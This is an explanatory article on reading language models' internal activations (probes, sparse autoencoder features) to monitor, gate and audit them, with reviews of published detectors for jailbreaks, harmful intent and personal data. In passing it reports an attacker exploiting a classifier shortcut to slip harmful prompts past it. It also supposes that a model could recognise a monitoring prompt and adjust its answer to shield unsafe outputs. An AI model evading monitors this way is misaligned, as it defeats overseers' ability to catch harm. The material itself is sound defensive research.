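# Using a neural network's internal features at run time to monitor, gate and audit it

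## What a feature index is and how a program can use it

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output, and whoever runs the network can read them while it works. Each of these numbers, or a vector of them, is called an activation. Engineers who run language models have begun to use activations as warning signs. A program checks a chosen few on every request and raises an alarm, stops the reply or writes a log entry when they pass a limit. The program finds each number by its position, called its index, so it can use a number even when nobody knows what it represents, which is often the case.

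### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is the original lookup plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token alone. Each token's vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

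An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, adds a constant vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Each entry of the output is a neuron. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that specialise in rare tokens, writes a neuron's address as layer.index, so 20.1234 would be neuron 1,234 of layer 20.

Entries of the residual stream have indices too, but there is less reason to expect any single entry to be meaningful. In theory, an engineer could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in every position. Real models depart somewhat from this theory because some positions are special, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm.

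### Why one neuron responds to several things

Few neurons in large language models seem to respond to only one thing, so a neuron such as 20.1234 is unlikely to respond to threats and nothing else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical example, a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An alarm triggered by this neuron would go off for both "Lisbon" and "04/07/1965".

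The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five properties of differing importance in two numbers. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

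Representing five properties as the directions of a regular pentagon causes interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the two far directions. Setting negative values to zero removes the negative errors but leaves the positive ones, which the network can tolerate if the properties rarely occur together. Higher dimensions allow many more properties with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions as far fewer properties active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons than properties. It is less certain how closely large models follow this toy model, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors were unsure what would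 generalise.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the properties lie along directions that match no single neuron, a monitor needs a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a longer vector in which few entries are non-zero. Each entry of the longer vector is called a sparse feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. A feature fires when its value is above zero. A "unit" is anything inside the model that a program can address by an index, whether a neuron or a sparse feature.

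Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the two halves. For an activation vector h, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(W(h − c) + b)

and the decoder computes

ĥ = Dz + c

Training sets the values of the matrices W and D and the constant vectors b and c. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of W works as a template, so the better h matches row i, the larger z_i becomes. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero.

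The penalty also shrinks the entries that should stay large. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred a rule called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries use a third rule, JumpReLU, which keeps an entry only if it exceeds its own threshold, which is set during training.

For an example that can be worked by hand, suppose h = (2, 1), c is zero, the encoder has four rows, and every entry of b is −0.5. The last column applies ReLU and then TopK, the order used in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on training TopK dictionaries.

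| Index | Encoder row | Row times h | With bias | After ReLU | After TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under ReLU, indices 0, 1 and 3 fire, with values 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Under TopK with k = 1, only index 0 fires. The active indices differ even though the input and weights are the same, so the selection rule is part of a dictionary's definition. If the decoder's columns were the same four vectors, the ReLU version would rebuild h as (2, 0), which is wrong in the second entry. Training would keep adjusting the weights to reduce such errors.

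Training never eliminates a dictionary's reconstruction errors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues built a dictionary with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A monitor that reads only the dictionary's features cannot detect whatever the reconstruction loses.

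### An index is a coordinate

A feature index, such as 1234, is a position in a list of features called a dictionary. There are many dictionaries, and the same index can refer to a different feature in each. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues sparse features, has a page for index 1234 in a dictionary for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. That feature fires on about one token in 300, and one of its machine-written labels is "Followed by an infinitive verb". In a dictionary for the very start of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, the feature at index 1234 fires on about one token in 6,000 and is labelled as mentions of a person named "Johansen".

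An index identifies a feature only within a particular dictionary, and the same layer of a model can have several dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* and *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m* both take their input from the residual stream at layer 12 of the same model, but the first has 16,384 features and the second has 1,048,576, so index 500,000 exists only in the second. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a newer collection for one version of Gemma 3, includes residual-stream dictionaries in four widths and three levels of sparsity. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, trains a separate dictionary for every layer. The 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, at two sparsity settings, therefore have 72 dictionaries, each with its own feature 1,234.

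A feature index is meaningful only with a model version, a layer and, for sparse features, a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues write 34M/31164353 for a feature that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge and 1M/3 for one that fires on transit infrastructure. This notation gives only the dictionary and the index, which is enough in their paper because the model and the layer never change. A log that will be used after the model is updated needs to include the model version and layer too, since the same index can refer to something else once the model is updated or the dictionary is retrained.

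### From activations to a score

A linear probe is the oldest way to classify activations, and it does not use the dictionary. It computes a weighted sum of the raw activations and compares it with a threshold. With weights (0.5, 1), the vector (2, 1) scores 2, which is above a threshold of 1.5 and so raises an alarm. Fitting the weights requires labelled examples.

Probes already run in commercial products. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team at Google added them to production deployments of Gemini. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, list others that detect deception, high-stakes conversations and jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules). A probe can also use a single sparse feature. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each index in a dictionary, using only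 that feature's value, and kept the index whose probe did best. Researchers disagree about whether sparse features make better detectors than raw activations.

Probes and features both give one score per token, but an operator usually wants one per message, so the token scores have to be pooled, for example by taking their mean or maximum. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, their mean is 0.85 and their maximum is 3.0, so a threshold of 1 flags the message only if the maximum is used. The maximum is suited to dangerous content that appears in only a word or two, but it can also flag a long, harmless text because of one odd token.

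A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so 20 alarms on 1,000 harmless messages give a rate of 2%. Its false negative rate is the share of target cases that it misses, so missing 5 of 50 fraudulent messages gives a rate of 10%. Raising the score threshold for flagging lowers the first rate and raises the second, which makes it hard to compare two monitors with different thresholds. AUROC allows a comparison without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random target case above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. For example, if two target cases score 3 and 1 and two harmless cases score 2 and 0, the target case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks cases, so someone must still choose a threshold that gives acceptable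 error rates.

### Monitoring, gating and auditing

A monitor produces a score or an alarm while the model runs and does nothing else. Mallagundla and Patel built one that assigns each token of a reply to one of seven business topics, so it would detect a billing assistant drifting into tax advice mid-answer. Their static version keeps 150 of the 16,384 indices at each of the last ten layers of a Gemma 3 model, and a small network predicts the topic from the resulting 1,500 numbers per token. They trained it on finished conversations and ran it on replies in progress. This works because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, whether the model is reading the text or writing it.

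A gate adds a rule that turns the score into an action: allow, block, escalate or reroute. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, offer a compact example. They run safe and unsafe conversations through a model and record, for each sparse feature, its highest value in each conversation. They then compute

s = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe)

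A feature that averages 3 on unsafe conversations and 1 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each side, gets a score of s = 2. The monitor uses the 32 or so features with the highest scores. At each token the model writes, the program multiplies each of these features' current values by its s and adds up the products. If the total exceeds a set threshold, the program gates the model by stopping generation there. To monitor the model instead, the program would write the total to a file.

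Auditing examines the record after the model has run. The Qwen team studied a case in which a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. They ranked the sparse features by how strongly each had fired on the faulty reply and found a Chinese-language feature, index 6159, near the top. When they generated the reply again with that feature suppressed, the Chinese disappeared. The suppression test is stronger evidence than the ranking, because many features will fire on a reply that contains Chinese without having caused it. To repeat this work, an auditor needs either the stored feature values or the input, model version and dictionary to recompute them.

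### What a missing label takes away

None of this arithmetic depends on a feature having a name. Liu and Deng (2026) stress in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that sparse features come out of training without names. People infer what each feature means later, from the texts on which it fires. Neuronpedia shows "No Explanations Found" for index 2234 in one dictionary for Gemma 3 12B. The formula for s would score that feature like any other, and if it scored well, a gate could use it to stop replies.

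An operator who doesn't know what a feature responds to can't predict when it will fire wrongly. Somebody who knows that a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge can guess that other bridges and San Francisco sights might activate it weakly, as Templeton and colleagues saw, and can test for this in advance. But suppose an unlabelled feature separates fraudulent emails from honest ones almost perfectly on the test set because most of the fraudulent examples happen to carry the same legal footer. The operator would have no reason to try an honest email with that footer until customers complained.

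A label is useful only as far as it is accurate, and many are guesses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a number and a concept as a description in words, and count a feature as interpretable only if its values track the presence of one concept. The machine-written labels on public pages often haven't been checked in this way. For index 12494 in a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia shows three labels from three language models: historical figures or events, code and technical terms, and "roles and treatment contexts". They cannot all be right. For an operator, a feature with labels like these is effectively unlabelled, because nobody has verified a description of what makes it fire.

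Even a plausible label can be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly for this feature on an automated test of labels. An operator who trusted that label would expect the feature to fire on "bus stop" too, and would mistake its failure to fire for a fault in the monitor.

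## Choosing between neurons, linear probes and sparse features

A monitor can read single neurons, a weighted sum of the raw activations (a linear probe), or the sparse features of a dictionary. Neurons take the least extra work, because the model already computes them. A linear probe also needs labelled examples. Sparse features need a dictionary, which takes a lot of data to train. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used about 144 billion tokens to train one for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most feature-based monitors also need labelled examples, to pick which of the many thousands of features to read. Sparse features are therefore worth using only if they catch more than neurons or a probe would, or work better on unfamiliar inputs.

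Researchers had good reason to expect sparse features to outperform ordinary linear probes. A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, enough to fit chance patterns in the training examples. A probe on 20 features has only 20 weights, and if each feature tracks one concept, the probe is less likely to fit such patterns. But a monitor that reads only features loses whatever the feature dictionary fails to reconstruct. In most published comparisons, though not all, features have done worse.

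These comparisons have mainly been between sparse features and linear probes, and few include neurons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of geographic facts by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated the facts from one another better than sparse features did, but this is a single result on a narrow task.

### Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers

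In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They trained them on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and one set written by people. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

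Pooling made a large difference. The researchers took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt and fitted the classifier to the resulting vector. If one feature has the values 0, 4 and 0 on three tokens, and another has 3, 0 and 0, the pooled vector is (4, 3), whereas a classifier that reads only the last token gets (0, 0). With this max-pooling, features beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset. On the prompts written by people, reading the last token worked better than max-pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations slightly outperformed the features. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, so the classifier may have overfitted to the synthetic data.

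The features did best when the format changed. The researchers translated one test set into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. On this set, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. However, the dictionary was trained on a mix heavy in biology text, and an operator who downloads a general-purpose dictionary will not have that advantage.

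The features also exposed a fault in the training data. One feature, which fires on formatting instructions typical of academic publishing, had a large negative weight, so it pushed the score towards "harmless". This shortcut worked on the training data because most of the synthetic prompts with such instructions were harmless. It was useless for detecting real danger, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit it to get harmful prompts past the classifier. The same attack worked on the raw-activation classifier, which had learned the same shortcut, though it was harder to notice there.

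The researchers found the shortcut by reading the texts that activated the heavily weighted features. An operator who uses features only as numbers would skip this step.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders. They chose a task on which they thought sparse features might have an advantage. The monitor had to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including when a jailbreak disguised the request, from the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

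The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting the text's words, so a probe could not succeed just by spotting alarming words. The team also tested the probes on a shifted distribution of 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

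A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it lost more accuracy on the shifted set than the linear probe did, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One possible cause was the dictionary's training data, which had included no real chat replies. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The team also fitted a linear probe to the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, to measure the effect of what the dictionary discards. With the original dictionary, performance fell by about 0.002 on ordinary test data and 0.048 on the shifted data. With a fine-tuned dictionary, the drop on the shifted data was still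 0.039. The dictionary evidently discards some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

This does not explain why the remaining features did not do better. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal dictionary would work poorly. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions or mix them with others. Or the misleading patterns in the training data may have features of their own, so training a sparse probe would not favor the genuine ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes.

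The linear probe achieved its near-perfect score after the researchers had used features to inspect and clean its training data. In an early version of the data, they found that one of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because all the questions were in the harmless set and all the harmful examples were instructions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, and they presume that a linear probe trained on the uncleaned data would have learned them too.

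In the discussion under the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment was a poor test of dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe whose only constraint is to use few features, and that a fairer test would let a person read what the features mean and remove the irrelevant ones. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a clear gap counts against features whatever its cause. The objection is a reasonable defence of interpretability research, but it does little to help an operator with unlabelled features, who has no descriptions for deciding which ones to remove.

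We also shouldn't expect 0.999 from linear probes in general. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies probes that detect harmful requests in four model families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The study doesn't compare the probes with sparse features, so it doesn't show that sparse features would do better.

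### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

A method can do badly on a single task by chance, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with targets ranging from grammatical errors to spam to whether a headline made the front page. They asked whether adding feature-based probes helps an engineer who already has the usual methods.

One study trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B for each of 113 datasets, kept whichever did best on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on test data. It then repeated the procedure with probes trained on sparse features added to the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly because some of these probes did worse on test data than the classifiers they replaced.

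The authors had expected features to show their worth under harder conditions, so they varied four of them:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding features |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in the target class | No average gain from adding features |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression on raw activations did better on average |
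| Covariate shift | Eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as another language | Logistic regression usually generalised better |

They repeated all but the last of these on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same overall outcome. Features did better on some datasets, so the results don't prove that features never help. But an engineer who adds them without a particular reason should expect no gain.

One of the shifted datasets, which tests detection of the phrase "living room", shows how a feature can fail. Feature 122774 of one dictionary detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French. Its label, which mentioned living rooms and parlours, did not indicate this limitation. Of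 the eight features that best separated the English examples, the best on French reached only 0.65, and its label was about laboratory equipment.

Anthropic's classifiers coped well with translation, but the two results may be compatible, because those classifiers could draw on many features from a dictionary rich in the relevant subject, while this one relied on a single feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two ways a dictionary can break up a concept. It can split the concept over several features, or a specialised feature can take over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. In either case, an inactive feature is poor evidence that the information is missing from the model.

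Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why Anthropic's team had found an advantage, and they mainly suspected the baseline. Anthropic's researchers had max-pooled the raw activations as they had the features, taking each coordinate's highest value over the prompt. This makes sense for features because each is supposed to mean something on its own, but it makes little sense for the residual stream, whose individual coordinates are largely arbitrary.

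A better baseline for raw activations learns where to look. It has two vectors of weights, q and v. For each token's activation vector x, the product x·v gives a score and x·q determines how much that score counts. A softmax turns the x·q values into positive shares that add up to 1, and the probe's output is the weighted average

Σ softmax(x·q) × (x·v)

summed over the tokens. If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2 and shares of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the output is about 2.7, so a single telling token can dominate. People call this an attention probe, because attention layers weight tokens in a similar way.

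The result depended heavily on the baseline. When both methods used only the last token, features won on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the features across tokens raised this share to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets, but it fell to 8.7% once the baseline on raw activations could also use attention probes. When a paper reports that features beat linear probes, it is worth first checking whether both methods could use the whole text.

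In the experiments, dictionaries in which more features fire per token gave better probes, so they are the better choice for an operator who still wants to use features. The total number of features in the dictionary hardly mattered. Probes that used more features also did better, which suggests that a monitor reading only one or two features would do worse.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested linear, attention, feature-based and other probes on spam and dishonesty, using only one to ten examples of the target. Training on hundreds or thousands of harmless examples, rather than just as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Using a language model to double the number of positive examples helped a little more, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made results worse,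 probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style. An operator with few examples may gain more from a better mix of training data than from switching to a different kind of internal signal.

### The Rakuten deployment

The most notable result in favour of features comes from a commercial product. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find and filter personal data in messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the system and described it with Rakuten staff in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), so neither party was a neutral judge of the outcome.

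The system runs a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the model that answers the user. It converts each token's activations at layer 12 of this small model into features from a dictionary of 32,768, and a classifier uses them to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifiers entirely on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

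On the real messages, the feature-based classifier found more of the personal data than classifiers on raw activations, including attention probes. Its lead over the ordinary raw-activation classifiers was especially large because they lost far more accuracy when moved from synthetic to real data. Unlike Anthropic's comparison, this one included a strong pooled baseline.

In the report, the feature-based classifier had an F1 score of 96%, while prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data gave 51%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right and the share of targets that the monitor finds.) This is strong evidence for reading a small model's activations instead of prompting it, but it doesn't show whether to read them through a dictionary. Goodfire also put the classifier's cost at 10 to 500 times lower than that of prompting larger models that performed about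 as well, but a classifier on raw activations would save about as much.

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task. DeBERTa matched the feature-based classifier when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that features are still more flexible. Once the side model is running, adding another classifier takes almost no extra compute and leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas each new task requires retraining the fine-tuned model or adding a second one. This argument is fair for a company with dozens of rules to enforce but weak if there is only one.

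The result surprised Goodfire's researchers, who knew of the earlier negative findings. They offered four possible reasons for the difference:

- **Language.** Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. This explanation has the most direct support, because the advantage of features on synthetic data disappeared when Goodfire used English alone. The language tests used different dictionaries, though, so they do not isolate the effect cleanly.
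- **The size of the shift.** Moving from synthetic to real messages may change the inputs more than the shifts in earlier studies did. Nobody has measured these shifts on a common scale, so this remains a guess.
- **A smaller dictionary.** It had 8 features for every dimension of the activations, where Goodfire reckons most earlier work used 32. Larger dictionaries tend to split one concept into several narrow features, and a classifier with little training data may miss some of them. Against this, Kantamneni and colleagues tried dictionaries from about 16,000 to 1 million features and saw almost no effect of size.
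- **Labelling tokens.** The classifier judged each token in its place, while most earlier tests judged whole prompts. A phone number is also a more definite thing than harmful intent, so it is easier to believe that a dictionary has suitable features for it.

The type of classifier may also have mattered. Goodfire used collections of decision trees for the main comparison, and a decision tree typically tests one coordinate at a time. This suits features better than raw activations, whose information is spread over many coordinates. Bricken and colleagues had also found that decision trees performed better when built on features. The type of classifier cannot be the entire explanation, because the attention probes on raw activations do not have this limitation and also performed worse than the features.

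In a separate test, when Goodfire mislabelled up to half of the personal data in the training set, features generally performed better than raw activations, even in English. That contradicts the 113-dataset study. For now, the Rakuten result is a good reason to test features when training data is synthetic and traffic is multilingual, but it does not overturn the general finding.

### Asking the model first

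An operator willing to use more computing power per request can also use what Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing. The program appends a question to the text, such as "Does this passage contain violence?", and runs the model on both. A linear probe then reads the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token, which makes it easier for the probe to detect.

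The two OpenAI researchers compared this method with others for detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. With plenty of examples, max-pooled features did about as well, and for harassment just 10 features were competitive. Both methods usually beat a plain linear probe at the last token. Max-pooled features did worse on film reviews with little training data, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise.

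This result is more favourable to features than most, but the raw-activation probes in the comparison used only the last token, the maximum or the mean. The comparison did not include an attention probe, the baseline that had cut the features' win rate by more than half elsewhere. Features also did less well on shifted data, where the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on single messages and tested on conversations. In two of four cases, max-pooled features generalised worse than the plain linear probe, while prompted probing matched or beat the linear probe in all four.

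Adding the question means the model has to process the text again in a new format. If the question comes after the text, several monitors can share most of that work because their prompts differ only in the final words. A more speculative risk is that a model disposed to protect unsafe outputs could recognise the question as monitoring and adjust its activations or answer. A probe on the original run adds no text for the model to react to. Combining the question with sparse features did not substantially improve results. As in the Rakuten case, a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly outperformed the best of these methods, though it had a larger training set.

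### Keeping only which features fire

A monitor can simplify its input further by recording only whether each feature fired, not how strongly. Storing a single bit per feature makes logs smaller and easier to search, but it also makes a very weak activation look the same as a very strong one.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested a version of this called binarisation in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (EMNLP 2025). They added up each feature's values over all tokens of a text, then replaced the total with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. A feature with a value of 0.6 on each of two tokens has a total of 1.2, so it becomes 1, as does a feature that reaches 40 on a single token. If the text had contained only one of those two tokens, the first feature would have become 0. The result therefore depends partly on the length of the text, and it doesn't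 distinguish a total just above 1 from a much larger one.

The loss did surprisingly little harm in their tests. On safety tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic language, binarising the full set of features gave better results than a probe on raw activations. But binarising could make results worse when the researchers first kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token. Anthropic's decision trees are consistent with the favourable result, since their thresholds were close to zero and so mostly checked whether a feature had fired at all. But those trees were less accurate than classifiers that used the full values.

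The comparison with raw activations is weaker than it looks, because the features came from every token while the raw-activation probe used only the last one. Even so, the detailed results for toxic language in several languages show almost no difference. At the best layer of Gemma 2 9B, features had an F1 score of 0.794 and raw activations 0.792. Classifiers trained on English and tested on other languages scored 15% to 20% lower on F1 than classifiers trained on the language being tested.

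Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarisation with a threshold of 1, but they applied it after max-pooling instead of adding, and found that it made their probes worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against blaming the disagreement on any one choice, because the studies also differ in their data, feature selection and classifiers. They recommend comparing feature-based probes with supervised probes on the original activations, given the same information.

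If an operator logs the full feature values, an engineer can later binarise them, try a different threshold or recompute a weighted score such as NExT-Guard's. Doing any of this would require running the model again if the log held only the indices.

### Matching the signal to the task

A linear probe on raw activations is the sensible default, or an attention probe if the evidence may be anywhere in a long text. The table lists conditions that strengthen the case for this default or favor a different choice.

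| Conditions | Signal to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear target, good labelled data | Linear probe | Near-perfect in the test by Smith and colleagues; hard to beat across 113 datasets |
| Evidence scattered through long texts | Attention probe, with max-pooled features as the rival | Features won 8.7% of the time against this baseline in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Few labelled examples, computing power to spare | Prompted probe | Most data-efficient method for Tillman and Mossing |
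| One to ten examples of the target | Any probe, trained with many harmless examples | Gains of about 0.05 in AUROC for Tyagi and Heimersheim |
| Synthetic training data, multilingual traffic | Features and raw activations side by side | Features won for Goodfire, in a report by the supplier |
| Suspected shortcuts in the training data | Sparse features, with a person reading the texts on which they fire | Found real faults at Anthropic and DeepMind, though simpler methods can too |
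| One fixed task, enough data to fine-tune | Small fine-tuned model | Matched or beat features at Rakuten |
| Room to store only indices | Binarised features, after a check against full values | Helped Gallifant and colleagues, hurt in a later repeat |
| No dictionary, but a need for separately addressable units | Neurons | Very few direct comparisons |

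## Selecting unlabelled features and testing what they detect

An operator who uses sparse features still has to choose a few dozen from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Reading their descriptions is slow, and many descriptions are wrong, so most procedures select features statistically, keeping those whose values differ most between target cases and harmless ones. This method doesn't require descriptions, but some features score well for reasons that make them poor monitors.

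### NExT-Guard's procedure

Fang and colleagues built NExT-Guard to stop unsafe replies while a model is still writing them. Most safety classifiers judge finished text, which the user may already have read. A classifier that judges every token can act sooner, but training one normally requires people to mark which tokens are unsafe. NExT-Guard needs only one safe-or-unsafe label per conversation, which public safety datasets already supply. It passes the text through Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which the Qwen team trained to classify finished text, and uses a feature dictionary to read that model's activations.

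To weight the features, the researchers run safe and unsafe conversations through the model as plain text. They omit the special tokens that normally separate chat turns because those tokens often produce extreme activations and rarely appear in the data used to train dictionaries.

The weight s_j of feature j is its standardised mean difference, (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its highest value in each conversation. The program stops the reply when the weighted sum of the current values v_j of the 32 or so chosen features, Σ s_j × v_j, exceeds a threshold. Here is the calculation for a monitor with two features and a threshold of 1.5:

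| Feature | Mean, unsafe | Mean, safe | Deviation, unsafe | Deviation, safe | Weight | Value at this token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The total is 1.7, so the reply stops, although neither feature would have crossed the threshold alone.

The weights don't account for the scale of each feature's values. If all of B's values were ten times larger, its weight would still be 0.25, but its contribution at this token would be 5, enough to trigger the gate by itself. An engineer can prevent this by dividing each feature's values by their standard deviation before adding them up.

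The formula also undervalues features that rarely fire. Suppose a feature never fires on safe conversations and fires at a constant strength on a share p of the unsafe ones. Its weight is √(p/(1−p)), however strongly it fires. The weight is 1 if the feature fires on half of the unsafe conversations, but only 0.14 if it fires on 2% of them. That is lower than the weight of the mediocre feature B, even though this feature produces no false alarms. A monitor that keeps only the top 32 features could easily leave out every feature for an uncommon kind of harm. Ranking the features separately for each kind of harm would help.

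Otherwise, the exact statistic seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried linear correlation, mutual information and F1, and got very similar rankings. The choice of layer mattered much more. On three test datasets, features from layer 9 scored about 20 points lower on F1 than features from layer 18, while layer 27 did about as well as layer 18.

### How well NExT-Guard did

Fang and colleagues compared NExT-Guard with nine classifiers that judge finished text and five that judge text as it arrives. The table gives the average F1 over three datasets of user prompts and three of model replies.

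| Monitor | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| Best classifier of finished text | 88.6 (WildGuard-7B) | 78.0 (Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen) |
| Best token-by-token classifier | 84.4 (Qwen3Guard-0.6B-Stream) | 77.0 (Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream) |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the model that NExT-Guard reads | 84.4 | 77.7 |

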